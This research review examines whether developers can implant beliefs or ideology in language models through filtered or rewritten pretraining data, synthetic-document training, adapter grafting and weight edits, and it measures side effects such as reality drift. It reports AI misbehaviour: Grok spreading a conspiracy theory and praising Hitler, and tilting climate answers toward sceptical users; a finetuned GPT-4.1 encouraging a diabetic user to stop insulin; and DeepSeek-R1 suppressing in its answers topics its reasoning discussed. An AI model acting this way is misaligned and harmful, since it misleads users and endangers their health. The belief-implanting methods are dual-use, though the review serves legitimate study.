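In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, having deliberately reduced the model's ability to attack software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed this ability rising steadily as it scaled up post-training. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

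Moonshot also trained a version without the removal, a rare controlled comparison from a commercial developer. On an internal test of writing working attacks on recently disclosed flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model solved about nine tenths as many tasks, and Maier notes that it is still much better at this than its predecessor.

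The general coding data probably explain much of what remained, since someone who understands how a program works already knows much of what they need to break it. Moonshot was removing a skill, which may be easier than a fact to rebuild from related material. But related material also supports a belief about the climate, so a developer who removes only the text that states the belief, and only from the later stages of training, should expect a similarly partial result.

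### Why rewriting is harder

To give the model a new account, the developer has to rewrite the documents rather than delete them. Price isn't the main obstacle. At the price per token that Slocum and colleagues paid for synthetic text, rewriting Olmo 3's whole pretraining corpus would cost roughly $5 million to $24 million, several times the estimated cost of its training run. Rewriting only the 8% or so that a keyword list might flag would cost $400,000 to $2 million.

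The bigger problem is that every document that bears on the claim has to agree. If a developer changes a table of temperatures, they must also change the papers that cite it, the textbook chart based on it, the insurer's report that attributes higher premiums to warmer seas, and the forum post about a ski resort that closed for lack of snow. A keyword search would find the papers but might miss the forum post.

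Missed documents also do more harm after rewriting than after removal. In tests, the term list in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the relevant documents. That study's pretraining corpus held about 410 million documents. If 1% of them concerned a contested claim, a filter that good would miss about 82,000, twice as many as Slocum and colleagues used to implant a belief. These would leave the model with some unwanted knowledge after removal, whereas after rewriting they would contradict the new account. The rewritten documents would outnumber them by about 50 to 1, so the model would probably favour the new account, but it could also learn the old one and return to it under scrutiny.

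The model that rewrites the corpus will also add beliefs it learned from the old one wherever its instructions don't settle a detail. This happened in Wang and colleagues' first drafts, which a model wrote without the universe context. A few paragraphs of context are enough to prevent this for a single claim. An ideology would need a context that covers thousands of claims and how they fit together, and nobody has published one. A single rewriting model could also spread its tone through the whole corpus, and Graham and colleagues' experiment on food safety suggests that tone alone can change a model's outlook.

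In a small test of rewriting, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce two false versions of 24,453 biology papers, one with changes subtle enough to escape a non-expert and one with drastic changes. They mixed each version into the midtraining of a model trained on filtered data, expecting the errors to further reduce its knowledge of the real biology. Overall, the false papers added no clear protection beyond filtering, and they often raised the model's score on questions about it.

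The researchers suspect that the papers failed to implant coherent false beliefs because Claude rewrote each one separately, with no shared account of what was supposed to be true. The false papers may also have made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better on multiple-choice questions. Since the tests checked only for the true answers, they don't show which false claims, if any, the model came to believe.

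No public experiment appears to have rewritten a whole pretraining corpus to fit an ideology, so predictions about doing so are extrapolated from much smaller experiments.

### Whether a revision survives post-training

A developer who revises the corpus still has to turn the resulting model into an assistant. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests whether the effects of midtraining last through that process. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose to behave well, the second on the same number of documents in which AI systems behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

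OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning post-training, though its detailed results are more mixed. On multiple-choice questions close to the content of the documents, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who wrote the documents. On five of seven tests in ordinary conversation, models trained on documents about good behaviour and bad behaviour scored about the same. On one of the other two, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. When the models acted as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

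Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a similar loss on a smaller scale. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals, and compared it with a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. The model trained on documents scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for the model trained on pairs. This advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of contributions, which includes the finding that the effect survives later finetuning.

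The comparison between the two formats is also uneven. The model trained on question-and-answer pairs learned from about 190,000 relevant tokens, because its loss counted only the short answers, while the other model learned from 5.1 million. This difference probably explains some of the gap between 77% and 40%.

Both studies tested values and behaviour. Factual beliefs may last longer, since assistants keep most of the facts they learned in pretraining. Later training in mathematics and coding directly shapes how a model behaves as an assistant, but it is unlikely to change the model's view of the climate. A fact supported by millions of pretraining documents should also be harder to change than a value taught by 3,000 documents at the end.

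Post-training could undo a factual revision if its examples contradict the revised facts. Developers often use answers from earlier models as training examples, and those answers can repeat the old beliefs. A developer who has revised the corpus needs to check these answers too, just as Moonshot had to remove security material from two stages of training.

### Training on an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. In grafting, a developer trains an adapter on an early checkpoint and then adds it, unchanged, to the finished assistant:

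W′ = W(finished) + γBA, where B and A come from training on W(early).

If this worked well, a developer could teach the new account to a model that had not yet become an assistant, then transfer it without repeating the post-training. *Graft organisms*, a collection of adapters released in 2026, tests the idea on Olmo 3's published checkpoints. The adapters were trained on documents that present a fact or value as established knowledge. One makes the model bring up animal welfare unprompted.

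The closer the early checkpoint was to the finished model, the better the trait transferred. In the model with 7 billion weights, an adapter trained on the checkpoint from the end of main pretraining had almost no effect on the assistant, but one trained after the first step of post-training worked as well as training the assistant directly. In the model with 32 billion weights, an adapter trained on the checkpoint from the end of midtraining fully transferred a set of ethical values, and it preserved the model's abilities better than direct training did. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

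An adapter corrects a particular set of weights, and early adapters may fail because later training changes the weights around them. The failure of the earliest graft doesn't show that a belief learned in pretraining would disappear, because post-training never acts on a grafted revision. In ordinary midtraining, post-training acts on a model that already contains the revision and can build on it or erase it.

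### Whether models discount fabricated documents

Models might also learn to recognise fabricated documents and give them less weight. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a self-described speculative online essay, raises this possibility for synthetic stories of well-behaved AI. It argues that language models are good at inferring who wrote a text and could notice that no genuine document refers to the fabricated ones. It cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models learned to judge the quality of documents and absorbed less from the poor ones. The essay also suggests that a model that later realised what its developer had done might distrust the developer, like a child who discovers that its parents lied about the outside world.

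A careful reasoner would certainly discount such documents. Let f be the probability that someone would fabricate a set of documents claiming that the Earth has not warmed, whatever the truth. If genuine documents would make that claim only when it is true, the whole set favours the claim by at most

1 / f to 1.

With f at 50%, 40,000 documents are worth odds of only 2 to 1, and adding more from the same source changes nothing.

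Current models do not seem to reason this way when they learn from documents. Slocum and colleagues' model came to believe documents that it rated as machine-written, whatever the reputation of their sources. Even an explicit warning that a document is fabricated may have little effect, as negation neglect shows. A reply to the essay adds that a model has little awareness of its own situation during pretraining, and that by the time it can reflect on its training, it will have read many kinds of synthetic text and have no special reason to single out these documents.

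However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that references to trusted institutions were especially effective in their documents, which suggests that sources sometimes matter. The essay also points out that Slocum and colleagues' least plausible claims were brittle and looked different inside the model from real knowledge. A better-informed model might find many more claims implausible.

The author's best argument is about scale. One project that added stories of well-behaved AI to pretraining used 11 billion tokens, over 500 times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for each claim. A rewritten corpus would be larger still. The model would have fewer genuine documents to compare with the false ones, but also far more examples to learn what a rewritten document looks like.

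## Measuring the damage to the rest of the model

Because a model uses the same weights for many purposes, a developer needs to compare the revised model with the original on subjects unrelated to the revision. Retraining can reduce a model's general ability, such as its skill at mathematics, and its fluency, meaning whether its answers read normally and stop when they should. It can also make the model worse at telling true statements from false ones and real things from invented ones. Researchers have measured general ability far more often than fluency or the ability to make these distinctions.

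### Repeated weight edits

In 2024 Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues reported that editing a model's weights harmed its general abilities. The harm comes from accumulation. After n successive edits, the edited matrix is

W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

ROME's formula keeps the effect of each Δ on ordinary keys small, but not zero. Over n edits, the total effect grows roughly with √n if the individual effects are unrelated, and with n if they all point in the same direction. Ten thousand edits would then disturb an unrelated fact between 100 and 10,000 times as much as one edit does.

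After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J scored no better than chance. AlphaEdit only delays the decline, until about 5,000 edits in Suresh and Hariharan's tests. If a contested claim needs 200 triples, a developer would reach 5,000 edits after 25 claims.

### Conflicting results from document training

The evidence on whether training on synthetic documents damages a model's other abilities looks contradictory. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They found no change beyond noise on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

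In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues found heavy losses in a larger model of the same family. They took five of the invented claims from the negation neglect experiments, including Ed Sheeran's Olympic medal, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B on each. Each training set contained 10,000 documents about the claim, 5,000 ordinary pretraining documents and 5,000 examples of a model following instructions. They also tried adding an adapter from the pretrained model to the finished assistant. The table gives average scores in per cent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format.

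| Measure | Original assistant | Assistant trained on the documents | Assistant with grafted adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false claim | 9.8 | 92.8 | 81.8 |
| GPQA | 62.1 | 29.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.8 | 59.0 | 74.8 |
| IFEval | 81.8 | 76.0 | 82.1 |
| Email tasks using software tools | 86.7 | 71.4 | 86.9 |

Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so the retrained assistant had lost most of its measurable skill in graduate-level science after learning one false story. Stopping sooner would not have prevented the damage. Its belief in the story reached the grafted model's level after 25% to 38% of the training, and by then its score had already fallen to 37.0% on GPQA and 59.4% on MMLU-Pro.

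Nobody has run both set-ups on the same model, so explanations of the disagreement are partly guesswork. One likely factor is how much the test depends on long reasoning. Nutter and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before it answered. In separate experiments, researchers trained several models on chat answers written by a different model. Scores on MLLU, where the answer is a single letter, mostly held steady, while scores on hard mathematics sometimes fell steeply. A little further training on the model's own earlier answers recovered most of the loss, so the model evidently still had the ability but had learned a style of reasoning that it used badly. Synthetic documents are also written by another model and may have a similar effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because IFEval needs little reasoning and scores on it fell too.

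The amount and format of the training text also matter. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on only 50 to 200 answers in ordinary chat format, and its GSM8K score stayed within one percentage point of the original for all but one dataset. That dataset, 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety, lowered the score by 16.2 points. Accurate answers to the same questions caused no such drop, so in this case the content of the training data made the difference.

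Apollo's staff used much more text, about 20 million tokens, and scores fell on both IFEval and MMLU-Pro. They sometimes left out the ordinary web pages, which may have contributed. They had not been tracking general ability until a reader asked about it. This is probably common, since most people who use the method are studying behaviour and never intend to release the model.

Larger models may be damaged less. Nutter and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, on documents describing an AI system that promotes animal welfare. Its MMLU-Pro score fell by one point, from 81.8% to 80.8%. Its GPQA score fell by four points, which could be chance on a test of 198 questions. But the training also had a weaker effect on the model's beliefs. The model assigned a 73% probability to the invented companies and products in its documents being real, compared with about 95%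 for the smaller models. This weaker effect would explain the smaller loss as well as the model's size would.

### Putting the documents before post-training

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from changing the order of training. Nutter and colleagues started with the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B and post-trained their own assistants on 200,000 examples of conversation, science and software engineering. Before this post-training, they trained one assistant on about 40,000 animal-welfare documents and a control on ordinary educational text. They made a third assistant by training the post-trained control on the animal-welfare documents.

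| Measure (%) | No documents | Documents, then post-training | Post-training, then documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.8 | 91.8 | 2.5 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 73.7 | 54.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.0 | 38.5 | 42.7 |
| GPQA | 19.7 | 24.7 | 35.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.0 | 7.4 | 47.0 |
| Expression of the trained behaviour | 28.6 | 45.9 | 65.8 |

When the model was trained on the documents last, it could barely do school mathematics and refused nearly half of a set of harmless requests. It lost almost nothing when it was trained on them first. Another team reports the same for Nemotron 3, a model with 120 billion weights, which after post-training used the facts in its synthetic documents and matched the abilities of a version not trained on them.

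The learning rate, which is the size of each training step, also mattered. When Nutter and colleagues kept the documents last but cut the learning rate to a fifth, the model scored 87% on GSM8K. It still scored 56.7 on the behaviour, more than the model trained on the documents first. Much of the collapse therefore came from too high a learning rate. The assistants the team built were also weak. The control scored 19.7% on GPQA, which is below the score for guessing and suggests that many of its answers were in a form the test could not mark.

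Training on the documents first gives post-training a chance to weaken the revision, and here the behaviour scored 45.9 instead of 65.8. Grafting avoids that problem, and on the five false claims it preserved nearly all of the model's abilities, though belief fell by 11 points. It worked less well on Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight assistant. The grafted model lost almost no ability, but none of its answers to questions about the invented things in its documents treated them as real, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The grafting may have done little damage there only because it installed so little.

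### Answers that do not stop

An assistant ends each answer with a special stop token. Synthetic documents don't follow the chat format, and a model trained on them can fail to produce that token. Apollo's staff use "gibberish" to describe answers that begin normally but continue into random tokens or text resembling a web page when they should end. This affected 2% to 10% of answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and almost none from Kimi K2.5. Adding stop tokens to the training documents did not fix the problem.

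A few per cent is a lot in a public chatbot. If the faults occur independently, the probability of at least one in a conversation of ten answers is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% at the lower rate, and 1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65% at the higher one.

The difference between the two models shows that a developer can't rely on a figure measured on someone else's model. Some developers also can't repeat post-training as a remedy. OpenAI did not release the pretrained version of gpt-oss, so outside developers can train only the finished assistant.

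### Telling true statements from false ones

A revised model is supposed to believe one or more new falsehoods and still tell true statements from false ones on everything else. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this with a probe and 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". For Llama-3 8B, the author compared the probe's average probability of truth for the true statements with its average for the false ones.

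| Further training | Examples | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic that depends on location | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
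| Mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three false stories narrowed the gap, while the two sets of conversations did not. The author concludes that exposure to falsehood specifically makes truth harder to separate from falsehood. But the mathematics problems, which contained no deliberate falsehoods, narrowed the gap to 0.75, more than the baking story did. An abrupt change of subject or style may therefore be enough to narrow the gap.

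The table also doesn't control for the number or format of the documents. The gap shrank as the number of documents grew, so the arithmetic story may have done the most damage because it had the most documents, not because it was the strangest. The controls that left the gap unchanged were dialogues, while the false stories were articles and reports. A developer can't tell how much of the loss comes from the falsehood and how much from the format until someone tests an equal number of machine-written documents about something true.

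A narrower gap between true and false statements can also mean different things. In the 8B model, scores for false statements stayed near zero while scores for true ones fell, as if the model had become less confident overall. In the 3B model, true statements stayed at 0.92 or above, while false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. The gap remained narrower when the author refitted the probe after training, so a change in the direction along which the model represents truth does not fully explain it.

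### Telling real things from invented ones

Synthetic documents are full of invented studies, institutes and experts. A model has to accept these for the revision to work, and it may become readier to accept others. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift, and their test for it is simple. It asks, "Is orrenite real or fictional?", starts the answer with "It is", and reads the probabilities of the two possible next words:

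p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

Sutradhar and Roger paired 24 invented names with real names of the same kind, including minerals, rivers, treaties and companies. For example, they paired orrenite, an invented mineral, with olivine, a real one. A second set matched famous fictional names with real ones, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. Separation is the average p for the real names minus the average p for the invented or fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

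| Qwen3-8B | Real names | Invented names | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After documents about one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| After prompt-conditioned training | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

None of the training documents were about orrenite or the other test names. The model stayed as confident in real things, but it now gave things that do not exist a one-in-three chance of being real. Separation fell much less for famous fiction, from 0.992 to 0.925.

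The drift was worse in Qwen3-14B after Nutter and colleagues trained it on documents about four behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare. One version gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter 55%, up from 1%. Adding the tag that Slocum and colleagues recommend cut the average probability it gave to invented names being real from 59% to 28%. That is still above the original model's figure of under 6%, though Nutter and colleagues say the tag largely removes the drift. The tag also weakened the trained behaviour.

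The effect on conversation is less certain, because the test forces a choice between two words and a model may do better when it answers freely. Training Olmo 3's assistant on the animal-welfare documents raised the average probability for famous fictional names from 5% to 40%. But when the model answered in its own words, it treated such names as real in 2% of cases, the same as before the training. The researchers report no comparable figure for invented names, which are more worrying because the model has no memory of a novel or film to draw on.

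Probes and the word test give different results about what has changed. In the Qwen3-14B models trained on behaviours, the probe's average fell from 76% to 60% for real things and rose only from 45% to 50% for invented ones. The word test on the same models mainly showed a rise for invented things. The safest conclusion is that the two groups have moved closer together, which results from both methods support.

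### What a developer with only standard benchmarks would miss

Suppose a developer trains Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents saying that the Earth has not warmed, then runs MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K. If the results match those of Sutradhar and Roger, all three scores are unchanged, and the developer concludes that the training did not damage the model outside the subject of global warming.

A user then asks whether a report from a certain climate institute is genuine. Imagine that the model says "real" with the probabilities in the table. From the original model, that answer would favour the institute's existence by

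0.946 / 0.008 ≈ 118 to 1.

From the revised model, it would favour it by

0.963 / 0.343 ≈ 2.8 to 1.

Before retraining, the model's statement that a study was real was strong evidence that the study existed. Now it is very weak evidence. The ability to tell real studies from invented ones is one of the worst to lose on a contested subject, where people often cite dubious studies. None of the three benchmarks would reveal this loss, because their questions are about things that exist.

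Capability benchmarks such as GSM8K would also miss a drop in a model's willingness to challenge users' delusions. Graham and colleagues wrote prompts in which users express dangerous delusions, and scored how strongly each model pushed back on a scale from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74. The version trained on accurate food-safety advice in a wellness magazine's tone scored 0.58, although its GSM8K result was normal. The version trained on pseudoscience scored 0.10, and it encouraged a user who had stopped taking insulin because he blamed his diabetes on blocked chakras.

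Preferences can become unstable in the same unnoticed way. Following Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, Nutter and colleagues had models choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and estimated the probability P that the model prefers one item to the other. The average of

|2P − 1|

is 1 if the model always chooses the same way and 0 if it might as well toss a coin. Training on one false claim lowered it from 0.65 to 0.31 in Qwen3-14B. Even in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the exam scores hardly moved, training on the animal-welfare documents lowered it from 0.68 to 0.57.

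The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. The homemade assistant trained on documents last improved on GPQA and MMLU-Pro but lost its ability to do school mathematics, so a developer who ran only those two benchmarks would have reported an improvement.

### Measurements nobody has made

The evidence on reality drift in very large models comes mainly from the DeepSeek experiment, which involved one behaviour and one training run. It did not install any false facts, political or otherwise. The experiments on training order used far less post-training than a commercial model receives, and no reinforcement learning.

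The larger unknown is the effect of revising many facts at once. Almost every model above learned a single false story. In Llama-3 8B, one story narrowed the gap between true and false statements by about 0.15 on average. If each further story narrowed it by the same amount, six stories would close it. That is surely too pessimistic, since later stories might do less harm, but no public experiment appears to have measured how the damage grows with the number of stories.

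Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-conditioned model comes closest. It was trained on documents about roughly 1,000 facts and kept a separation of 0.842, better than the models that learned just one. The true facts and ordinary questions in its training may have protected it. However, it takes its facts from the prompt, so it did not have to hold a thousand false beliefs at the same time. A developer planning a new worldview could train separate copies of the same model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 connected claims, then test each copy on invented studies and institutions from the subject those claims cover.

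## What Grok and Chinese models show about revision in practice

xAI and several Chinese developers already change what their models say about politics. Most of Grok's documented changes in 2025 came from prompts, and Chinese models mostly leave out or deflect what their government doesn't want discussed. Neither case is public evidence that a developer has trained a coherent alternative worldview into a model.

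### Grok's instructions in 2025

When Musk announced his plan to rewrite the training corpus in June 2025, he also asked users of his social network X for "divisive facts", by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect but true. Axios reports that some replies denied the Holocaust or promoted other conspiracy theories.

His stated aim was to correct errors and bias, and part of his complaint is fair. Pretraining rewards widely repeated errors, and most chatbots lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces Grok 4's system prompt, which asked for a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint. But a politically balanced model could still be wrong about the facts, so removing a slant and correcting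 errors are different tasks.

Outsiders could see changes to Grok's system prompt. In May 2025, a staff member added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false conspiracy theory, and Grok began to mention it in unrelated conversations. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI also told it to assume that some media information was biased. Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", according to the same report. It then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect, then restored it on 15 July.

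The New York Times measured the effect of such instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters used Grok's API, the interface that lets other software use a model, and supplied the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

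One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. With the July prompt, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The answer that had originally annoyed Musk was that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. That answer and the July one could both be true, because deadlier violence can occur in fewer incidents. So a prompt can change the slant of an answer just by changing which facts the model includes.

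The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions in its prompt. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This suggests that Grok's conservative outlook came from the instructions, since an outlook learned in training should have remained without them.

The speed of some changes also suggests that xAI made them by editing prompts. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns. xAI could not have rewritten a corpus and retrained a large model overnight.

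Users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts, without being asked to, before answering political questions. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* leaves open whether this behavior came from finetuning or hidden instructions. xAI apparently stopped it by changing the prompt. In either case, Grok probably hadn't learned Musk's opinions as its own if it had to look them up.

### Measurements of later versions

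More recent tests suggest that more than Grok's public prompt has changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations. A simulated user revealed a political view in small talk, asked a question and then twice pressed for a direct answer. Timoneda accessed Grok through xAI's API, so the public chatbot's editorial instructions probably didn't affect the results.

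Two language models scored each answer on climate change from 0 to 10, where 10 means warming is serious and caused by humans. The last column shows how far a system's answers moved each time the user pressed it.

| System | User gave no view | Strongly sceptical user | User who strongly accepted the evidence | Change per press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 | +0.14 |
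| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 | +0.06 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 4 | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 | +0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 | +0.85 |

Most of Grok's answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. Between a fifth and a third took the sceptic's side outright. This departs from the evidence and from xAI's stated aim of correcting errors, but it does not look like a revised belief. Grok gave nearly the full consensus answer to users who had said nothing about their views, and it moved towards the consensus when pressed. A model that believed warming was mostly natural should do neither. Agreement with the user can't fully explain this either, since Grok also scored lower with users who accepted the evidence than with those who gave no view.

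Timoneda had also asked Grok 3 the abortion questions in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), Grok 3's positions averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals, giving them answers between 3.9 and 4.7, but its answers to strong conservatives averaged 0.83. Both versions often declined to take a position. If refusals count as neutral, the overall averages are 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so reporting only these averages would have shown little change.

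The Grok 3 conversations were not part of the preregistered study, and some of the averages rest on few answers. Timoneda also points out that they show a change in behaviour but not whether xAI intended it. Ordinary post-training could be enough to cause the change, without a rewritten corpus, given that Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1 across ten subjects by training it on 200 answers about economics.

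Grok also stands out in other audits, though how consistently varies between them. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from the 2026 Swedish election. Grok was the most distinctive, with an average correlation of 0.63 with the other models. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, it scored +1.92, close to the +2 of two right-wing parties, while the other models averaged +0.79. It was also more favourable to deporting people for minor offences (+1.43, compared with +0.63).

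In *PoliticsBench*, by contrast, Grok's average was only −7.8, with a standard deviation of 30.8 across the 20 scenarios. The standard error is therefore

30.8 / √20 ≈ 6.9,

and the average is not reliably different from zero. Grok's scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models. That doesn't suggest a settled outlook, though a benchmark this small can't rule one out.

xAI has had opportunities to change the corpus. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 uses a new foundation model with 1.5 trillion weights. Musk's announcement mentioned extra data from the coding tool Cursor, but not a rewritten corpus. Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 and had still not appeared in early December, when versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk has said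 that Grok 5's training will include 25 years of SpaceX's data, which he hopes will make it an excellent engineer. No public account appears to confirm that xAI has trained any version of Grok on a corpus rewritten to correct its politics.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, is the closest thing to a public sample of such rewriting. Musk considered Wikipedia too liberal. Adair (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles and added material from elsewhere online. Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through the million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

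Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. A second Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. But he also says that Grokipedia has details and context that Wikipedia lacks, and that some of its articles are better balanced. Rewriting a training corpus in this way would add errors along with the information Musk wanted.

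Grokipedia later stalled. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) quotes researchers who examined 225,496 suggested edits. They found a mass rewrite around 14 March 2026, but no decisions on suggested edits in the three months before their analysis. The last approvals for the ChatGPT article were on 24 April. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September.

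Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A classifier estimated how probable it was that the author of each sentence supported conservatives, and how probable that the author supported liberals. The average difference between the two probabilities is a biography's "lean". For 1,022 politicians, the researchers also had a score x from votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). Grokipedia's lean differed from Wikipedia's by approximately

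0.067 + 0.227x.

For a Republican with a score of 0.5, this gives a shift of 0.18 to the right. The shift is zero at x = −0.067/0.227, or about −0.3, so politicians more liberal than that move left. This explains why Grokipedia moved about nine in ten Republican biographies to the right in February but only about half of the Democratic ones. The pattern was almost identical in November, after the March rewrite.

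Musk's political interests don't explain the pattern. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent heavily shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races without its money, a difference that could easily be chance. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, though they acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's positions. If they are right, a model trained on Grokipedia would learn many partisan voices rather than a single worldview.

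*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four language models, including Grok, to judge the neutrality of articles about members of government, and Grok itself rated Grokipedia's content as biased. Grokipedia may still influence other systems. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to a count that Koch and Posztos quote.

### What Chinese models leave unsaid

Chinese developers have a legal reason to control political answers. As Timoneda notes, rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar content that endangers national unity. A US congressional committee found in April 2025 that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses on subjects such as democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

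DeepSeek-R1 was a useful model to audit because it shows its reasoning before its answer. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics. They chose the topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored, and added 20 uncensored topics for comparison. For each reply they calculated

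relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning).

For example, the score is zero if the reasoning names a protest and the answer doesn't. DeepSeek scored zero on 72 of the sensitive topics, or about 11%. For another 12 topics (1.9%), it returned an error or nothing. None of the 20 comparison topics produced either result. Suppression was most common for law, politics and history, and the researchers found none for technology or the environment.

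These rates are far below 85% because an answer that names the topic and then repeats the government's position still gets a good score. To catch subtler changes, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers were less likely than V3's to include words such as "transparency" and "government", and more likely to include words typical of the state newspaper *People's Daily*, such as "innovation". This evidence is weaker, since two models will word any answer differently and V3 may have learned to avoid the same subjects.

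When R1 discusses an event in its reasoning but avoids it in its answer, it is suppressing information, as the Qwen models do. But reasoning is an imperfect record of belief. Qiu and colleagues suspect that R1 avoided some historical topics in both its reasoning and its answer. R1's use of official wording might also reflect real belief in the official account, but counting words can't show whether it does.

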